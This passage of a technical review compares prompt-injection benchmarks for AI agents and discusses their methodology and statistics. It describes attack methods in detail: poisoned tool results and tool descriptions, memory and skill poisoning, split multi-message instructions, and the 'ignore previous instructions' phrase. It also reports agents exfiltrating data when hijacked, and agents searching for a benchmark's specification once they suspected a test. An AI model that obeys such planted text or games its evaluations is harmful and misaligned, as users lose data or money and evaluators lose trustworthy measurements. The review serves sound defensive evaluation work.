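- The content changes the agent's decision without appearing in the sink. A poisoned search result makes the agent send its findings to an outside address.
- The content passes through memory between sessions. An agent stores a confidential forecast on one day and puts it in a report three days later.

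This makes runtime-generated input measurable, because the tester can trace a recalled note back to whatever put it there. Cai and colleagues built TaintBench to test programs that do this tracing, with 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the 400 scenarios, information is supposed to flow from the source to the sink, and in the other half, both may appear but no information should flow between them. Their own program, NeuroTaint, found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier system that relies mainly on labels and known paths between tools, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

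To detect a changed decision, NeuroTaint uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have called the sink if the source had returned something neutral. This prediction is a guess, because the agent was never run with the neutral content. In a reproducible environment, a tester can replace the content and run the agent again, as AgentSecBench does with its benign twins.

### Ground truth, retesting, safety and cost

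TaintBench also shows why it helps to know the right answer in advance. In 14 scenarios, the sink's text resembles the source only because both concern the same topic, and NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in all 14. On live data, with no known answer to check against, a tester relying on NeuroTaint would probably have counted these as successful attacks.

Fixed labels can still be wrong for a particular run. Cai and colleagues label each scenario by what it was designed to do, and two of them reviewed all 400 templates. When they ran the scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 mini, NeuroTaint's recall, the share of intended flows that it found, fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink. If so, NeuroTaint was marked as missing flows that never happened.

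A developer who repairs an agent also needs to repeat the attack that beat it. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running a security benchmark whenever the software changes and blocking a release if attack success rises by more than 2 percentage points on any attack vector. The model, settings, seeds and tools should stay fixed within each run. The rule would be unreliable with the 100 trials per vector they suggest as an example. At a success rate of 30%, the standard error of the difference between two independent sets of 100 trials is 6.5 points, so the rule would block roughly one harmless release in three on a single vector. Repeating identical cases would help, through the same cancellation as when comparing two agents, but a developer would probably still need many more trials.

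Fixing the inputs also makes tests safer and less expensive. A test on live services can harm people who never agreed to take part, while a test on a mock bank puts no one's money at risk. *BrowseComp-Plus* uses fixed documents partly to avoid the fees for commercial search services.

Access to the live web can also let agents find information about the test itself. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents that, after processing about 30 million tokens on a web-search benchmark, began to suspect they were being tested and searched for the benchmark's specification. In the security work their paper covers, such as finding software flaws, an agent could look up the answer. An agent under attack might likewise find a description of the injection and refuse to follow it for that reason, even though it would have obeyed an unpublished one.

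### Stale content and tuned systems

Fixed inputs become outdated. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite network intrusion detection datasets from the early 1990s, which researchers kept using for over a decade although they were obsolete within two years. In tests of security work, outdated inputs tend to inflate scores, because developers publish fixes for the flaws in the test and newer models learn those fixes in training.

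The argument only partly applies to injection tests. A two-year-old injection still gives a fair comparison of two agents' resistance to that injection. However, if developers have since trained their models on it, its success rate against both agents may be near zero, and a buyer can no longer learn much about new attacks from the comparison.

Saved pages also need maintenance. *BrowseComp-Plus* left out some of the original benchmark's tasks because their pages had expired or had no accessible content. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents' abilities, tried to restore these tasks by having agents based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 search the web for working replacements. This may tilt the repaired set towards questions that those two models can answer, a bias that is harder to notice than the variation removed by fixing the content.

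Developers can also tune a system to a fixed test, sometimes without meaning to cheat. The best defence in AgentSecBench combined several measures and stopped every attack. One of its steps deletes strings that look like the benchmark's secret markers. A real secret, such as a supplier's account number, wouldn't look like that, so the perfect score partly reflects knowledge of the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues hypothesise that familiarity with a benchmark's format can raise a model's scores even if it has never been trained on the actual cases.

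One proposal is to treat a benchmark like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that testers update as conditions change. The tasks can stay fixed within each edition so that agents can still be compared. Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable, but a tester can run a few agents on both the old and new tasks to estimate how much the difficulty changed.

### Internal validity and realism

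A comparison has internal validity if the difference it measures comes from the agents and not from something else in the test. Fixing the inputs helps with this, but it doesn't make them resemble the inputs agents will meet in use. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) separates outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity means the benchmark gives a positive result if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. Task validity means an agent succeeds if and only if it has the ability being tested. Planting a known string makes the outcome easy to check, but an agent that withholds the string might still leak a payroll file.

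Even if each kind of attack is realistic, the mixture may not be. A benchmark's overall ASR is a weighted average of its rates for each kind of attack:

$$\text{ASR} = \sum_{j} w_j \, \text{ASR}_j$$

AgentSecBench gives its three kinds of attack equal weight, so a defence that removes other customers' records has an attack success rate of 33%, better than the 44% for wrapping untrusted text in markers. But removing records does nothing about tool attacks, which succeeded every time. If 80% of real attacks were tool attacks and 10% were of each other kind, the rate would be 80% for removing records and 61% for the markers. The ranking would reverse with no change to the inputs or the measurements. Running more controlled cases wouldn't determine the right weights, which have to come from observing real use.

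Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the choice as a balance between completeness, realism and feasibility. They suggest a compact core of repeatable tests, plus one or two more realistic scenarios for each family of attack vectors. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which results should count when the two sets differ. If an agent does well on the core and badly in the realistic scenarios, a buyer should probably weigh the scenarios that resemble their own use more heavily, even though they are fewer and noisier.

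### Sampling live content repeatedly

The attribution argument requires that differences in content don't favour one agent. Fixing the content achieves this, but running both agents side by side on live content many times can too. If April's injections are stronger than March's, they are stronger against both agents, and most of that effect cancels in the comparison. For conditions that change over time, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend time-stratified sampling, or spreading the trials across different periods.

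Some of the effect of content will remain, because one day's attacks may happen to suit A's weaknesses and another day's may suit B's. Suppose this makes the gap between the agents vary from day to day with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 6 points. With $n$ cases per agent spread evenly over $k$ days, and treating the days as independent, the standard error of the average gap is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

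| Cases per agent, with an ASR near 30% | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 400 on one day | 6.8 points |
| 4,000 on one day | 6.1 points |
| 20 on each of 20 days | 3.5 points |

Running ten times as many cases on one day barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 400 cases over 20 days cuts it by almost half. The 6-point figure is invented, and a tester would have to estimate the real value from the results.

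The two agents must also be equally likely to see each version of the content. The tester should run them at the same time and from the same location, because websites can show different pages to different visitors. They need separate accounts, and neither should be able to change what the other reads. If assistant A posts a question on a supplier's public page, B may read it a minute later. The tester should also log every page, so that the inputs can at least be traced.

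Attacks may also be too rare to measure this way. If one page in 1,000 carried an injection and each case involved one page, 400 cases would include an average of 0.4 attacks. The tester could insert attacks into live pages on their way to the agent, without changing the websites. The tester could then control and reproduce the attack text, but the rest of the page would still be live.

The China Mobile draft excludes live data that nobody can reproduce. This rule is therefore stricter than fair comparison requires, at least when the agents run together, but it makes more sense for a rating that has to last. If a new assistant appears six months later, a tester using live content has to run A and B again alongside it, and by then the provider may have withdrawn one of them.

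## What existing benchmarks admit as input

Most existing benchmarks avoid live content. They differ in how much of the agent's input the tester writes word for word and how much depends on what the agent does. Some are fixed-transcript tests, or nearly so, and others are fixed-environment tests. A few collect material that strangers wrote for real agents and keep it unchanged.

### Fixed text

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024), an early benchmark for indirect prompt injection, consists almost entirely of prepared text. Each case starts after the agent has made the correct tool call. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a doctor, and the tool returns a review containing an instruction to book an appointment. The tester scores what the agent does next.

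The attacker controls one field of the tool's result. In the doctor example, this field is the text of the review, because a stranger could write that but not the name or the rating. GPT-4 drafted the cases and people corrected them. About 30% of the drafted attacks left out a detail that the harmful tool needed, such as which currency to sell Bitcoin for. Zhan and colleagues added the missing details because an agent would otherwise have had to ask for them, and the test would have counted this as resistance.

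Combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions gives 1,054 cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions need only one tool call to cause harm. The other 32 tell the agent to fetch private data and then email it to the attacker. GPT-4 makes up this data during the test, so that part of the input isn't fixed.

A GPT-4 agent with a standard tool-use prompt obeyed 23.6% of the attacks. When the testers began each attack with a sentence telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions, the rate rose to 47.0%. The same sentence reduced Claude 2's rate from 11.4% to 3.4%. These models are now outdated, but the results are an early warning that the same wording can make attacks more effective on one model and less effective on another.

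The b3 benchmark takes the idea further by testing a single model call. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, call each test a threat snapshot. It contains the full context $C_t$ that the model $m$ would receive at step $t$, a rule for inserting an attack $a$ into that context, and a rule for scoring the output from 0 to 1:

$$s(a) = \text{score}\big(m(C_t^{p}(a))\big)$$

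where $C_t^{p}(a)$ is the context with the attack in it. In one example, a coding assistant has loaded a file of project rules, and the attacker has added a rule telling it to import a malicious package. The score depends on whether the model's next output adds the package or plans to.

Bazinska and colleagues wrote ten snapshots, each with three levels of defence, and had members of the public write the attacks in an online game. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful ones against all seven models used in the game and kept the seven best for each of the 30 combinations of snapshot and level, or 210 in total. Testing a new model takes 3,150 calls, because each attack is run five times at each of its snapshot's three levels.

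Only people who hold these 210 attacks can reproduce the test exactly. The researchers left the strongest attacks out of the public dataset to limit misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. The average score was 0.56 for the selected attacks and 0.18 for the public ones, so the public version is a much easier test.

In results from late 2025 covering 34 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure. Turning on reasoning made most models safer. Larger models were modestly safer than smaller ones with reasoning on, but no safer with it off.

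### Harm that takes several calls

A snapshot ends after one call, but many harms take several calls. For example, an invoice assistant might read a false instruction, save it to memory, and make a payment based on it a month later.

Bazinska and colleagues reply that a language model keeps no hidden state between calls. Everything that can influence a call is in the text the model receives for that call, so a tester can split a long attack into a series of snapshots, one for each step. They also argue that a model that is weak in a single call will be weak over several, and b3 itself uses only single-step attacks.

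They are right that the text contains everything the model knows, but as in any fixed-transcript test, the tester has to write it. If harm takes $k$ steps, then:

$$P(\text{harm}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the agent takes step $j$ after taking all the earlier ones. A snapshot of step $j$ estimates $p_j$ only if the prepared history resembles what this model would have written by then.

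The result also depends on which step the snapshot captures. In InjecAgent's data-stealing cases, the GPT-4 agent fetched the private data 32.7% of the time. Once it had the data, it emailed it to the attacker 97.7% of the time, so the whole attack worked in 31.9% of cases. A snapshot of the email step alone would greatly overstate the agent's vulnerability, while a snapshot of the fetching step would give nearly the right rate. A tester has to find the step at which the model is most likely to refuse, and that step may differ between models.

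The b3 score could be too high or too low for a complete agent, because an agent may be more or less vulnerable over several calls than it is in one. It may notice its mistake and stop, or it may resist the first attack and then meet a second. Like other fixed transcripts, a snapshot also leaves out the chance that the agent never retrieves the poisoned document, as Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge.

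### One AgentDojo case from start to finish

In a simulated environment, the tester doesn't need to guess the history, because the agent produces it. The tester writes the starting data and the code for the tools. A case from the office workspace in AgentDojo, as Debenedetti and colleagues describe its parts, goes like this:

1. **Initial state.** The user is Emma Johnson, an employee of an invented company. The program loads her inbox, calendar and cloud drive with dummy data, including an email with a Facebook security code. Some fields contain placeholders for attack text.
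2. **The two goals.** Emma asks how many appointments she has on 15 May 2024 and wants a summary of their descriptions. The attacker wants the agent to send the security code to an outside address.
3. **Choosing the placeholders.** Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it. The program finds the placeholders in those tools' outputs, so an agent that does the job in the expected way will come across the attack.
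4. **Attack text.** An attack function fills the placeholders. The standard attack is a message that claims to be from Emma, addresses the model by name, and asks it to do the attacker's task before the original one.
5. **Tool result.** The agent requests the appointments for that day. The tool reads the calendar and returns them with the attack text included. A hijacked agent would then look for the code in the inbox and email it, which changes the simulated mailbox.
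6. **Final check.** A security function compares the environment before and after the run, along with the agent's reply, and decides whether the attacker got the code. A separate function checks whether Emma got her summary.

The attacker can change only the text in the placeholders. The user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions stay fixed.

In the original tests from mid-2024, the standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o and 33.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 1.0% against Command R+. The low rate for Command R+ may reflect limited ability rather than better security. It completed only 25% of the user tasks when there was no attack, and the attacker's goals can take up to 20 steps, so it may often have followed the attacker's instructions but failed to complete them.

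In AgentDojo, small changes to the fixed text of an attack had large effects. On GPT-4o, the standard attack succeeded in 57.7% of cases, while a plain request to ignore previous instructions succeeded in 5.4%. Addressing GPT-4o as "Claude" cut the success rate from 45.8% to 23.7%. If every model were tested with attacks that addressed it as GPT-4o, the other models would probably look safer than they are. AgentDojo avoids this by inserting the correct name for each model, which keeps the attack comparable even though the text changes.

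The amount of text the attacker controls also seems to matter. Attacks on GPT-4o in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time. These attacks often appear in web pages the agent has to read, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the success rate is high because the attacker controls much of what the tools return there.

### Attackers with more access

AgentDojo tests one way in. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, test four, across ten scenarios such as finance and online shopping:

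- the user's request, to which the attacker adds an instruction
- the result of a tool call
- a memory database, where the agent looks up plans from earlier tasks that resemble the current one
- the system prompt, where the attacker hides an instruction that takes effect only when a trigger phrase appears in the user's request

ASB uses five standard wordings for its injections. One adds only the attacker's instruction. Three others precede that instruction with line breaks, a claim that the task is complete, or an order to ignore earlier instructions. The last combines all of these.

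The attack counts as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tools. The attacker therefore has to install those tools in the agent's toolkit as well as write the malicious text, even when the text arrives in an ordinary tool result. Zhang and colleagues defend giving attackers this access by pointing out that criminals can publish tools on API marketplaces and that people hire strangers to write their system prompts. Both scenarios are plausible, but neither applies to an attacker who only sends an invoice.

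In ASB (2024), the highest average attack success rate across 13 models was 84.30%. That rate isn't comparable with AgentDojo's from the same year, because the attackers had different powers and goals. ASB's higher rate may just reflect more generous assumptions about the attacker rather than less secure agents.

### Attacks tuned on one agent and then frozen

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate of the simulated environments, with more than 50 imitation services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. These copy the tools and screens that agents use on the real services. A tester can reset each service to a saved state, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

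The attacker can write to the user's request, tool descriptions, skills, and parts of the services that outsiders can reach, such as emails, calendar invitations and public reviews. One attack spreads its instructions over several messages that each look harmless. A calendar note contains an instruction to work through a to-do list. One item is to change the user's emergency contact to the attacker, and another is to send a deposit to the emergency contact. A benchmark with only one placeholder per case could not include this attack.

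An automated attacker wrote the injections. It had up to ten attempts to successfully attack a surrogate agent, such as GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's agent framework, and revised the attack after each failure. The researchers kept the attacks that worked, reviewed them by hand, and tested every agent on the same fixed set of 3,876 attacks. Of these, 1,998 came from outsiders and the rest from malicious users. Building the platform and the dataset took about 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in model fees.

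| Agent framework and model | Success rate of outsiders' attacks |
|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% |

Chen and colleagues found that OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 was well ahead of Claude Code in resisting attacks by outsiders, while Claude Code came first by a narrow margin when the user was the attacker. They nevertheless describe Claude Code as the most robust agent.

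Freezing the attacks gives every agent the same test, but the test may be harder for some agents than for others. The attacks had already beaten a GPT-5.1 surrogate, so they may transfer best to agents that resemble it. GPT-5.2 did worse in OpenAI's framework than in OpenClaw, which fits this explanation, although OpenClaw may simply be safer. Google's agent did worst of all despite having little in common with the surrogate, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. Testers could measure the effect by tuning a second set of attacks on a different agent and checking whether the ranking changes.

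Attack success rates varied by channel, as they did in EvoRiskBench. Attacks through skills and tool descriptions generally succeeded more often than those through emails and other data in the services.

### Real skills in a sandbox

In all the benchmarks so far, someone wrote the attacks for a test or a game. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) instead built *OpenSkillRisk* from skills that people had published for anyone to install. They collected 175,891 skills from two public marketplaces and narrowed them down to 263 using a rule-based scanner, language models and human reviewers. Of these, 139 are malicious whatever the circumstances. The other 124 may be safe if the user has clearly authorised what they do, but are dangerous if the agent only assumes that authorisation.

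The benchmark pairs each skill with a harmless user request and a set of files, including a fake home directory with fake passwords. Every request can be completed safely. The agent works in an isolated sandbox, where local stand-ins replace all outside services. Each stand-in gives a fixed response and records what the agent sent. If a skill tells the agent to upload the user's passwords, the tester can see any attempt, but nothing leaves the sandbox.

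Strangers wrote the skills, which are the dangerous part of the input, and the testers wrote everything else. The skills are reproducible because the testers saved them. They probably don't satisfy the China Mobile draft, which permits only synthetic attack samples with no working exploits as payloads. Liu and colleagues haven't disarmed all the skills, and they limit access to the raw files to people doing safety research. A tester who follows the draft would have to rewrite the skills first, which might make them less realistic.

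Across 15 combinations of model and harness, the share of cases in which agents carried out unsafe actions ranged from 17.11% (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) to 52.85% (Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro). The average was 22.0% for plainly malicious skills and 35.6% for skills whose danger depends on context, so an attack set with only plainly malicious skills would have left out the kind that succeeded more often on average.

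The test may be easier for agents than everyday use because its system prompt tells them to put the user's goal above a skill's instructions and warns that users may not know about hidden risks. It may also be harder in one respect, because the researchers revised each task until a trial agent reached the dangerous decision. In normal use, some of these skills might rarely lead an agent to that decision.

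### Real and simulated tools

*RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025) lets testers run tools against real services or in simulation. In real mode, the tools log in with access tokens, call services such as stock-price feeds and web search, and encounter real delays and errors. In simulated mode, they read and write a temporary table in memory. Fu and colleagues recommend simulation when real calls would be too expensive, too risky or subject to usage limits, though they acknowledge that it is less faithful.

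RAS-Eval counts 32 possible reasons for failure with real tools and 16 with simulated ones. These numbers seem to be calculated from its six basic ways to fail rather than observed. One of the six can occur only alone, and the other five can occur alone or together in 31 combinations, for a total of 32. If the tool itself can't crash, four remain instead of five, which gives 15 combinations and a total of 16. The difference therefore appears to be that simulated tools have no runtime faults, which matters for security mainly if an attacker can exploit an error or fake one.

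The attacker in RAS-Eval can replace what a tool returns or the parameters that the agent sends to it. Replacing the whole result requires control over the service, and replacing the parameters requires a position between the agent and its tools. The testers wrote 58 attack templates for 29 tools, one direct and one indirect for each. They then combined the templates across all the tools in a task. A task with $n$ tools has $2n$ possible attacks, which gives this many combinations:

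$$2^{2n} - 1$$

or 63 for a task with three tools. The 3,802 attack tasks are therefore mostly different mixtures of the same 58 templates, and a standard error that treated them as independent would be far too small.

Fu and colleagues ran the attacks on one model, GLM-4-Flash, with an average success rate of 73.44%. They didn't compare success rates for the same attacks in real and simulated mode, a comparison that would have been the most useful result for deciding whether simulated inputs are good enough.

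### Recording and replaying a service

A tester can also record a real service's responses instead of rebuilding the service. In record-and-replay, the test program sits between the agent and the outside world. During a first run, it passes on each request and saves it with the response. In later runs, it blocks the real connection, looks up each request in the recording and returns the saved response.

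A recording preserves material that testers would find hard to invent, such as the clutter on a supplier's page, an injection that a real attacker left there, or the exact wording of an error message. Like a saved web page, a recording is reproducible, and testers can add an attack to it. It should therefore satisfy the China Mobile draft's limit even though the original page did not.

The method fails when the agent asks for something that isn't in the recording. A new agent might search for "paper supplier bank details" when the recorded one searched for "supplier account number". Even if 95% of requests match, a run with 20 requests has only a 36% chance of matching throughout ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), assuming that the misses are independent. The tester then has four options, none of them very good:

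| Response to an unrecorded request | Problem |
|---|---|
| Return an error | The agent may give up, and the test may count this as a failed attack |
| Return the closest recorded response | The agent may receive an answer to a different question |
| Have a language model invent a response | The text changes between runs, and the injection may hijack the simulator |
| Contact the real service | The input is live again |

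Debenedetti and colleagues rejected a language model as simulator for the same reason that they rejected one as judge.

Misses, which are requests with no match in the recording, can also bias a comparison between agents. The agent that made the recording finds everything it needs, while an agent that works differently makes requests that were never recorded. Some of those differences may be good security habits. For example, if a careful assistant looks up the supplier's phone number before paying and the recording has no such page, the test blocks the behaviour that would have stopped the fraud. Testers should at least report how many misses each agent had and check whether the agents still rank in the same order on runs without misses.

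Recordings handle changes of state badly too. If an agent makes a payment and then checks the balance, the recorded balance comes from a run in which it paid a different amount or nothing, so the agent may conclude that the payment failed and send it again. The services in the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform avoid this by tracking what the agent has done, but someone had to build each one. The fixed stand-ins in OpenSkillRisk are closer to a recording. They are easy to write and work well when the tester only needs to know whether the agent tried to do something, but not when later steps depend on a believable answer.

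### Tool descriptions from third parties

An agent reads the descriptions of its tools before it calls any of them. *MCPTox* (2025) tests tool poisoning, in which the attack is placed in these descriptions. The attacker registers a tool on an MCP server with an ordinary-looking description that presents a malicious action as a required step. The agent may then take that step, treating it as part of using the tool properly. AgentDojo also includes tool descriptions, but the attacker can't change them.

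A tester can't cover tool descriptions just by moving existing attacks into them. When the experimenters adapted injections written for tool results and put them in tool descriptions, the success rate dropped sharply, which might have led a tester to conclude that descriptions were fairly safe. *MCPTox* also argues for testing on real-world servers, since tool poisoning threatens the whole collection of servers people install from. The owner of a real server can change its descriptions at any time, so a tester who wants to repeat the test needs to save the list of tools.

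*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) covers 12 attack types, including attacks through tool descriptions. Some come before the tool call, such as a malicious tool whose name clashes with a legitimate one. Others come afterwards, such as a false error message or a tool result that impersonates the user. The benchmark runs real tools through MCP instead of simulating them, with 405 tools and 2,000 attacks against ten agents. *MCPSecBench* (2025) also includes attacks on the protocol and the host application. Some of those may never give the model any text, so they fall within an input scope only if the system under test includes the software around the model.

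In *MCP Security Bench*, stronger models were more vulnerable because they were better at calling tools and following instructions. AgentDojo's 2024 results show a similar pattern, but in b3 the more capable models were generally safer. The benchmarks' designs may partly explain the difference. An attack in b3 needs only one output, so a weak model can do what the attacker wants about as easily as a strong one. In the other two benchmarks, a weak model may try to follow the attacker's instructions but fail. Another possible reason is that b3 tested newer models than AgentDojo did. To separate these explanations, a tester could run the same models on both kinds of test and count how often each one attempts the attack and how often it succeeds.

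### Coverage of the four input classes

The table compares these nine benchmarks by the China Mobile draft's four classes. "Varied" means the tester puts attacks or risky material into that class. "Fixed" means the class is present but the tester doesn't use it to attack, even if the agent's own text differs between runs. The knowledge-base column includes any stored document or record the agent reads, whether or not a retriever finds it.

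| Benchmark | Manual | Knowledge base | Third-party | Runtime-derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent (2024) | Fixed | Varied | Varied | Fixed |
| AgentDojo (2024) | Fixed | Varied | Varied | Fixed |
| ASB (2024) | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied, through memory |
| b3 (2025) | Varied | Varied | Varied | Scripted in advance |
| RAS-Eval (2025) | Fixed | Varied | Varied | Varied, through tool parameters |
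| MCPTox (2025) | Fixed | Absent | Varied | Absent |
| MSB (2025) | Fixed | Varied | Varied | Fixed |
| DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (2026) | Varied | Varied | Varied | Fixed |
| OpenSkillRisk (2026) | Fixed | Fixed | Varied | Fixed |

Some of these entries are debatable. The memory database in ASB holds plans from earlier tasks, but the agent searches it like a knowledge base, so one attack counts in two columns. ASB's attacks on the system prompt don't clearly belong in any of the four columns. The b3 entry differs from the rest because the testers write the whole context, including anything the agent supposedly did earlier.

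All nine benchmarks vary third-party data. The least covered class is runtime-derived input, which is data that the agent produces or recalls while it works. Only ASB and RAS-Eval attack through this class, and RAS-Eval does so by overwriting the agent's own tool parameters, which few outsiders could do. The evidence is also limited, since ASB's results come from 2024 models and RAS-Eval's attack results come from a single model. EvoRiskBench is a more recent exception to the low coverage, with session memory among its nine entry points.

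The draft's broad classes can hide other gaps. Kuang and colleagues compared nine benchmarks, including their own, and found that only theirs fully covered messages between agents or the delegation of work to subagents. The draft counts messages from other agents as third-party data, so the third-party data column looks complete despite this gap.

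## Which outputs count as a security failure

Two benchmarks can give an agent identical inputs and still disagree about whether it failed, because they score different outputs. Suppose the invoice assistant opens an invoice with a hidden instruction: the supplier has changed banks, so save the new account number and pay it. A tester could score the run at five points:

- harmful text, if the reply presents the false account number as genuine
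- a changed plan, if the assistant decides to pay the new account
- a memory write, if it saves the new number as the supplier's
- an attempted payment call, if it asks the payment tool to send money there
- a completed payment, if the money arrives

The China Mobile draft's four output classes cover all five points, but they put attempted and completed payments in the same class.

Suppose the assistant is run three times. In run A, it tries to pay the new account, but a rule against unfamiliar payees blocks the transfer. In run B, it pays the usual account, then saves the new number and tells the user to use it from now on. In run C, it plans to pay the new account but drops the plan after checking the supplier's records.

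| Scoring point | Run A | Run B | Run C | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Pass | Fail | Pass | 33% |
| Changed plan | Fail | Pass | Fail | 67% |
| Memory write | Pass | Fail | Pass | 33% |
| Attempted payment | Fail | Pass | Pass | 33% |
| Completed payment | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0% |

The same three runs give an attack success rate from 0% to 67%, depending on which outputs count as a failure. Run B is probably the most dangerous because the assistant will load the false number next month, but a benchmark that scores only payments would pass it.

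### Starting an attack and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) scored two points separately. It tested web agents on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. The attacker is an ordinary user who can post an issue or a comment but can't change the rest of the page. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the victim's project and changing the email address on the victim's account. Each goal was combined with two harmless user requests and two attack formats, which gives 84 cases.

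The intermediate rate is the share of cases in which the attack diverts the agent from the user's request. A language model, GPT-4o, decided this by reading the agent's reasoning and actions. The end-to-end rate is the share in which the agent completes the attacker's goal, which ordinary code checked in the final state of the websites. These are the results for agents whose system prompt had no added warning about injections:

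| Model | Intermediate rate | End-to-end rate | Completed, as a share of diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, with screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |

Which attack ranks as more successful can depend on whether a benchmark counts diversions or completed attacks. One attack format puts the whole instruction in the post, while the other hides it in the address of a link. The link diverted o1 in 41 of 42 cases, but o1 completed the attacker's goal in only 4. The plain instruction diverted o1 in 31 cases but led to 10 completed attacks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the same pattern, with 34 diversions and no completions for the link, and 11 diversions and 3 completions for the plain instruction. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which worked from screenshots, may not have seen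 the full address.

Other researchers can easily cite an attack success rate without saying whether it is intermediate or end-to-end. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for attack success rates of 16% to 86%, which are the intermediate rates. The end-to-end rates were 0% to 17%.

### Security or limited ability

To explain the gap, Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Sometimes it then returned to the user's request, which is real resistance, though late. But it also often clicked on irrelevant parts of the page while its reasoning showed it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence".

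The agents also did poorly on ordinary WebArena tasks using the same two sites: o1 completed 21%, GPT-4o with screenshots 14% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 2%. It would be surprising if they had been much better at completing an attacker's tasks.

If every completed attack also counts as a diversion, then:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{diverted}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{diverted})$$

Resistance to injection mostly lowers how often attacks divert an agent, while general ability raises the share of those attacks it completes. If o1 had been diverted just as often but had completed 80% of the attacks that diverted it, its end-to-end rate would have been 69% instead of 17%.

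A control outside the model can also block an attack. In *RedTeamCUA* (2025), attacks succeeded 66.19% of the time against GPT-4o but only 7.57% against Operator, an OpenAI product with built-in safety checks and requests for the user's confirmation. That protection counts if the system under test is the whole product, but it shows little about the model inside. Alpay and Alpay bound the rate of forbidden actions that get past a check. If an agent proposes forbidden actions at a rate $R$ and the check misses at most a share $r$ of them, the agent executes them at a rate of at most $rR$. For example, if an assistant proposes a bad payment in 40% of runs and the check misses 5% of those proposals, the assistant makes a bad payment in at most 2% of runs.

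To check whether an agent resisted an attack or was simply unable to carry it out, a tester can give it the attacker's goal as a legitimate request from the user. An agent that deletes a project when the user asks, but not when a stranger's comment tells it to, is resisting the attack. If it can't delete the project even when the user asks, the test hasn't measured its security against that attack.

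### What more capable agents have changed

Evtimov and colleagues warned that hijacking might become more effective as agents improved. A later test on WASP in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) only weakly supports that warning. Chow and colleagues built Baya, an agent that writes its whole program before reading anything from the live website, and compared it with two ordinary agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ordinary agent that used only a browser completed 52.3% of 581 WebArena tasks, far above the 2025 figures, although the task sets differ.

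The headline attack success rates were 0% for Baya, 25.5% for the browser-only agent and 16.2% for an ordinary agent that could also call the websites' programming interfaces. These are averages of the intermediate rates across three models and two sites. Baya and the browser-only agent both had end-to-end rates of 0% throughout. The agent that could call the interfaces completed only two attacks, both with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the Reddit copy. Baya's advantage almost disappears if only completed attacks count. It still seems worth having, because an agent that starts following a stranger's instructions depends on something later to stop it.

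Limited ability may still explain part of this gap. On the Reddit copy, the ordinary agents completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. When Gemini 3.5 Flash had both kinds of access there, attacks diverted it in 52.8% of cases, but it never completed the attacker's goal. It also finished only 27.8% of the users' requests.

*WeClawArena* (2026) tests agents that work together on behalf of different users. From Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.7, success on ordinary tasks rose from 32.3% to 61.3%, while the attack success rate fell from 29.1% to 3.0%. Lower ability can't explain the drop in successful attacks. But more capable agents aren't always more secure. On the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform, Chen and colleagues found that Google's agent with Gemini 3 Pro completed 87.0% of ordinary tasks and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.8%, but outsiders' attacks succeeded more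 than twice as often against Google's agent.

An agent that doesn't resist attacks does more harm as it becomes more capable. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots, and none of the models refused a task or asked for confirmation. With GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate was 72.22% at low reasoning effort, 75.00% at medium and 94.29% at high. WASP's warning therefore seems right for agents whose resistance stays the same, but developers have sometimes improved resistance faster than capability.

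### Leaks without an attacker

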